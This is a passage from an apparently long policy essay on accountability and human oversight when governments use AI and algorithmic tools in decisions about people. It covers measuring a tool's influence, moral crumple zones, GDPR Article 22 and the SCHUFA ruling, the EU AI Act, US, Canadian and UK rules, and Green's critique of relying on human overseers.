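| System prompt | One questionable instruction copied from office to office |
| Step in the decision, and number of cases | Where a shared fault would affect the most people |
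| Decisions with the output shown and hidden | Influence that override rates don't reveal |
| Errors found, by type | The same fault turning up in different places |

Britain's algorithmic transparency records provide some of the information needed to measure a model's influence. Marsh found them useful for identifying tools but says they give only a limited picture of how tools may influence decisions. A record of one tool in one department also can't show that several departments are making the same mistake.

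Records also go out of date quickly. Redbox, the British government's own chatbot for civil servants, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. Thousands of officials may have moved to a different source of advice within months. Unless a register records the date of that move, no one can check whether decisions changed with it.

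Freedom of information requests can reveal exactly what somebody asked, but only for a handful of prompts, such as Peter Kyle's seven. Marsh found no comparable release in Germany or Switzerland, and the German Chancellery's answer to his own request was overdue when he published in April 2026. Released prompts can make tests more realistic, but detecting convergence would take thousands of prompts and answers from many offices. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a random sample would be more useful for that, and could publish the counts without the conversations.

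### Cost, privacy and working to the metric

Good measurement takes a lot of time and work. *Dane County PSA RCT Update* (Greiner and Griffin, 2018), a progress report on the Dane County trial, mentions hiring someone to build a system for matching data from several databases, along with continuing checks on the data. The final report appeared almost seven years after the trial began. An office could easily replace its LLM several times in that period, so for LLMs it makes more sense to measure things that show up within weeks, such as decisions, edits and missed errors. In Colorado, measurement mainly took staff time, which the department had to divert from its backlog of real claims.

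Stored prompts also contain claimants' medical and financial details, and officials' half-formed thoughts. Colorado kept all claimant records inside the state's own secure system. That ruled out models hosted by an outside company, so the researchers adapted smaller open models that the state could run itself. An office can also limit who may read the logs and delete them on a set date after the deadline for appeals. The harder problem is that officials who expect colleagues to read their prompts may switch to a chatbot on their own phones, where the office can't monitor its influence.

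Staff will also adjust their work to improve any number that managers reward. If managers treat a 10% override rate as proof of independent thought, officials can reach it by overriding recommendations in cases where little is at stake. If reviewers earn praise for catching planted errors, they will learn to recognise planted errors. Randomised withholding is harder to game, because officials don't choose which outputs they see and there's no obviously good score to aim for. An office can reduce the temptation to game the other figures by reporting them for whole teams and keeping them out of individual appraisals, though this makes it harder to help a reviewer who misses most of the errors.

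## Who answers for a decision shaped by AI

Even when we know how much a tool influences decisions, it can still be unclear who must correct a bad one. Suppose an agency refuses a disability claim because its software overlooked a hospital letter. The official who signed the refusal relied on the software's summary, the agency says a person made the decision, and the supplier's contract describes the product as advisory. All of this is true, but the claimant remains unpaid until someone corrects the refusal.

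### Explaining, correcting, compensating and being punished

To answer for a decision can mean four different things: explaining it, correcting it, compensating the person it harmed, and accepting a sanction such as a fine or dismissal. Each can fall between the official, the agency and the supplier:

| Duty | Official | Agency | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Saw the output, but not how the tool produced it | Has the file, but perhaps not the model | Knows the model, but not the case |
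| Correct | May lack the power to reopen a case | Can reopen the case, but may not look for others like it | Can fix the model, but not past decisions |
| Compensate | Seldom pays personally | Has the money, but may dispute that it broke the law | May have limited its liability by contract |
| Be sanctioned | Easiest to identify | Pays fines with public money | Didn't make the decision |

The duties can be split between parties. An agency could explain the refusal, correct it and pay the claimant, then recover the cost from the supplier. But fulfilling one duty doesn't fulfil the others. In the humanities grants case, the court ordered the government to withdraw its termination notices, but the recipients may still need a separate case to get their money.

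Compensation from suppliers is particularly hard to get. The EU's new product liability rules apply to software sold from 9 December 2026 and don't require proof that the maker was careless. But they are limited to harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so a claimant who has only lost a benefit payment will normally have to seek compensation from the agency.

A fine is an odd way to punish a public body. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefit applicants' data. Taxpayers paid the fine and the money went back to the state, so the publicity may have hurt the administration more than the fine did.

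### Blaming the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a headline. The operators did make serious mistakes,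 but other people had made those mistakes likely.

Elish finds a similar problem in how US regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed. An AI tool with an override button could put an official in the same position. If people regard the tool as safe because she can reject its output, they will treat every bad output she accepts as her failure.

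In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

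The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that the dose hadn't been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests the technician escaped blame because they couldn't have known about the fault, and because investigators had months to find it before the public heard about the accidents. A moral crumple zone is therefore most likely after a sudden, public disaster that somebody nearby seemed able to stop. Wrongly refused benefits rarely fit that description, so in a benefits office it may be that nobody is blamed, at least until there is a scandal.

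Elish studies public perceptions, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. Her argument also seems to conflict with the evidence from bail, where following a recommendation may protect a judge from blame. Both can happen, depending on whether the institution that issued the recommendation stands by it. Kentucky's legislature had publicly asked judges to be lenient. A supplier whose contract calls its product advisory has offered no such support, and an official who follows that product may take the blame alone when it fails.

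### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

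The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made it harder for an office to avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign each decision, which the word "solely" seems to allow. The case is known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

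Article 22 applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee makes the final decision on the loan.

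The court worried that otherwise SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its logic, because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it, because it generally didn't know it. The first row of the table above shows this gap. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a law firm's commentary, Boardman reads the judgment as putting the duties of Article 22 on the credit agency as well as the lender.

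The court didn't define "strongly." Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. That finding is an agreement rate, which can be a poor guide to influence. Of the invented offices in the first section, the SCHUFA test would probably cover Office B, where the tool changed nothing even though officials nearly always agreed with it. The test might well miss Office C, where officials agreed with the tool only half the time but it changed the most.

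A court may have little choice, since OQ had no realistic way to run an experiment on German banks. Catching Office B does little harm if the main result is that more people learn how a score works. Missing Office C is worse. A court could address that by treating a high agreement rate as sufficient but not necessary, and also accepting evidence from cases in which officials didn't see the tool's output.

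It's less clear how the judgment applies to an agency that builds and uses its own tool. Part of the court's reasoning was about cases with three parties, where the party making the decision doesn't have the information. That reasoning applies less to an agency with its own model, because the agency has both the model and the file. The judgment also concerned a numerical score, and a court would have to decide whether it extends to an LLM's summary that leaves out the hospital letter.

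The law may change. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the European Commission has proposed moving Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change would matter because the CJEU held that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament also has a position.

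### What the overseer must be able to do

The GDPR's central test is whether a human took part in the decision. For "high-risk" systems, the EU's AI Act also sets out what that human must be able to do. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's credit and selecting job applicants.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the overseer must be able to

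- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system.

The supplier must make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them.

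The second item in the list, awareness of automation bias, is the weakest, because an official can be fully aware of the bias and still have it. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people about the assistants' bias didn't reduce its effect. Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether the assigned overseers catch errors, for instance by planting some in closed cases.

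Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe who could be harmed and how, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify a regulator, but don't need its approval.

Article 86 gives people affected by many of these systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An agency may struggle to explain the system's role honestly. "The caseworker considered the score along with other evidence" could be true whether or not the score changed the decision. To explain how much the score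 mattered, the agency would have to know what its officials decide without it.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, including when it doesn't "materially influence" the outcome, for example because it only does preparatory work. Systems that profile people don't qualify. The supplier itself assesses whether its system is exempt, often before anyone has used the product, when the system's influence can only be predicted.

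These rules don't help claimants yet, because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and later for AI built into regulated products. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports the May agreement on the new timetable, and Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June. Article 86 depends on the same list of systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Until then, a European with a complaint about a score will have to rely mostly on the GDPR.

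### What agencies must do before they use a tool

Every set of rules needs a test for which tools it covers, and the tests differ a lot:

| Rules | Which tools they cover |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those that decide alone, including scores on which others draw strongly |
| EU AI Act | Those with a listed use, unless they don't materially influence the outcome |
| US federal guidance | Those whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
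| Canadian federal directive | Those that make an administrative decision or support one |
| UK data protection law | Those that make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement |

Canada's directive has the broadest test. It covers a system that recommends refusals whether or not officials usually follow the recommendations, so nobody has to estimate the system's influence. Before using the system, the department must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The answers place the system at one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. The system may decide by itself at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments must also test for bias, train staff, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. The directive binds federal departments, but not provinces or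 cities.

American federal agencies have a similar list of duties but a narrower test for when those duties apply. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires them to test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it. They must then monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements for a particular use. The agency also decides whether a tool is high-impact, and a memo of this kind ordinarily doesn't give claimants grounds to sue. Most of the deployed high-impact tools in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information, which suggests that enforcement is weak.

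Some states have put their rules into legislation, which is harder to waive. Spatola cites a policy brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which between them use inventories, impact assessments, central governance bodies and mandatory human review. Montana's 2025 law, for example, requires a human in a responsible position to review certain AI recommendations and decisions by government bodies. Spatola considers such laws real progress, but warns that they could confuse human presence with human judgment. A reviewer who approves 200 recommendations in a morning has little time to judge each one.

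Britain has no single law on public-sector AI. Since early 2026, its data protection law has generally allowed significant automated decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must be told about the decision and be able to make representations, get human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and the more it relied on profiling, the harder that involvement may be to show. This test is better than asking whether somebody signed off on the decision, but an agency that can show meaningful involvement avoids the safeguards.

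British equality law can also require public bodies to check software for bias before they use it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, partly because the force had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The court accepted that the company might have commercial reasons, but held that the police couldn't pass their legal duty on to anyone else. A public body that can't get the information it needs from a supplier may therefore have to choose a different one.

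Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026) quotes the campaign group's director as saying that Britain has no "effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make these systems respect human rights. Given the facial recognition case, it's a bit unfair to say that no rules are mandatory, but the complaint that they aren't coherent is reasonable. The police lost that case because a man who objected to being scanned was willing to take them to court, and most people never find out that a tool was involved. Victoria Collins, one of the MPs supporting the group's report, argues that individuals shouldn't have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves.

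### Green's case against human oversight

Nearly all these rules rely on a person to catch the tool's mistakes. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they rest on an assumption nobody has tested. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. His argument against them goes roughly like this:

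1. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and explanations and training don't reliably fix this.
2. Requiring oversight therefore doesn't make a flawed tool safe.
3. It does make the tool look safe, so agencies can adopt tools that they would otherwise find hard to defend.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer.

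A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court is an example of the third step. The court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score whose formula the company kept secret in sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disagree with the score. For the fourth step, Green cites Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match and the police chief blamed poor detective work. The detective work was poor, but police had the wrong man's name only because the software supplied it.

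Green's first step is too strong if it means that people never catch errors. The Allegheny call workers often caught them, while most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made outcomes worse by overriding the algorithm. The evidence fits a weaker claim that oversight works in some offices and fails in others, and that nobody can tell from the policy which offices those are. Even this weaker claim undermines a rule that treats the presence of a human as a safeguard in itself.

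*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), which covers AI in public benefits, takes a more practical view. It argues that agencies will use these tools anyway, so improving oversight is better than giving up on it. It agrees with Green that an agency should first ask whether it needs an algorithm at all. But it also states that human oversight improves outcomes and reduces harm, citing Green's article in a footnote, though that article mostly argues the reverse. Elsewhere it acknowledges that there is little research on what oversight should look like in practice.

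Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution, without removing the humans. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency couldn't adopt the tool without approval.

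Suppose an agency wants to use a tool that recommends benefit refusals, and promises that caseworkers will check each one. Under most current rules, the agency records that promise in an assessment. Green's proposal would require the agency to show, before the tool affected anyone's payments, that its caseworkers catch most of the wrong refusals in the time they will have. The agency could test this in a trial on closed cases. If caseworkers caught only 30%, it would have to change the tool, change the checking or drop the idea.

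The first stage seems clearly worth having, and Canada's directive and Article 27 already require some of the paperwork for it, though not the proof that oversight works. The second stage is harder because elected bodies have limited time and can approve bad tools as easily as agencies can. Their approval could also give a tool the kind of legitimacy that Green worries about. Some American cities require a council vote before the police can buy surveillance technology, so votes are feasible for a few contentious tools. But a council couldn't vote on every prompt an official types into Copilot, and a rule that covers only formal projects would push some officials to use AI informally instead. It might make sense to reserve votes for tools that affect people's liberty, income or family life, and require only the evidence for the rest.

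### What an overseer needs

Suppose an agency has evidence that its caseworkers can catch the tool's errors. They will keep doing so only if their jobs allow it.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight as actual power to intervene, including the power to modify, suspend or end the use of a system. Someone must have the authority to switch the tool off. An official who can reverse individual refusals but can't report that the tool keeps losing hospital letters will keep having to reverse refusals caused by the same error.

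Caseworkers may not have time to check an AI tool's recommendations properly. Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 refusals a month, and three caseworkers have 120 hours each to check them. That is about 22 minutes per case. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can do only 480. The agency can hire more people, decide fewer cases or admit that the other 520 refusals are going out without a proper check. But many agencies buy these tools to save staff time, so they will be tempted to count the 22-minute checks as proper ones instead.

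An explanation from the tool isn't always useful. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly if checking the explanation is easier than doing the task without help, and if people have a reason to check. "Low medical evidence score" doesn't meet the first condition, because the caseworker has to read the whole file to check it. "No hospital letter after March" is better, because she can search for one.

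**Protection.** Suppose a caseworker loses 10 points of reputation if she overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong, but only 2 if she follows it and it turns out to be wrong. If q is the chance that the tool is wrong, overriding is in her interest only when

2q > 10(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 10/12, or about 83%. With equal penalties it would be 50%. She will therefore let through many refusals that she thinks are probably mistaken. An agency can narrow the gap by requiring a short reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one, by judging overrides on the evidence available at the time, and by banning targets for agreement with the tool.

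The person who hears an appeal against an AI-assisted decision should read the file before seeing the tool's output, or the appeal may repeat the original mistake. An appeals process also corrects only the errors that somebody contests. If a software fault affects 200 claimants and 20 appeal, the agency will correct 20 cases and leave 180 wrong, unless a successful appeal prompts it to search for the others.

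The laws secure some of these conditions much better than others:

| Condition | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | US federal guidance | Canadian directive | UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | Yes, for high-impact tools | Yes, at the upper two levels | Partly, through "meaningful" involvement |
| Time | Only as "necessary support" | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly |
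| Information | Yes | Mainly through testing and training | Mainly through testing and training | Not expressly for officials |
| Protection for overriding | No | No | No | No |
| Appeal | A right to an explanation, with appeals left to other laws | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | Yes, for automated decisions |

The row on protection is empty, although evidence from bail, immigration detention and health insurance suggests that consequences for staff can affect how closely they follow a tool. Legislators may have assumed that officials with the authority to disagree with a tool will do so. A rule against targets for how often staff agree with a tool would be short, cheap and fairly easy to enforce, because managers have to tell staff about a target, which tends to leave a record.

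All these rules also apply only to decisions about a particular person. If an LLM omits the option of slower trains from a minister's briefing paper on level crossings, there is no individual decision to appeal, so Articles 22 and 86 don't apply. The minister answers to parliament for the policy, but members of parliament can't ask about an option that neither they nor she ever saw.
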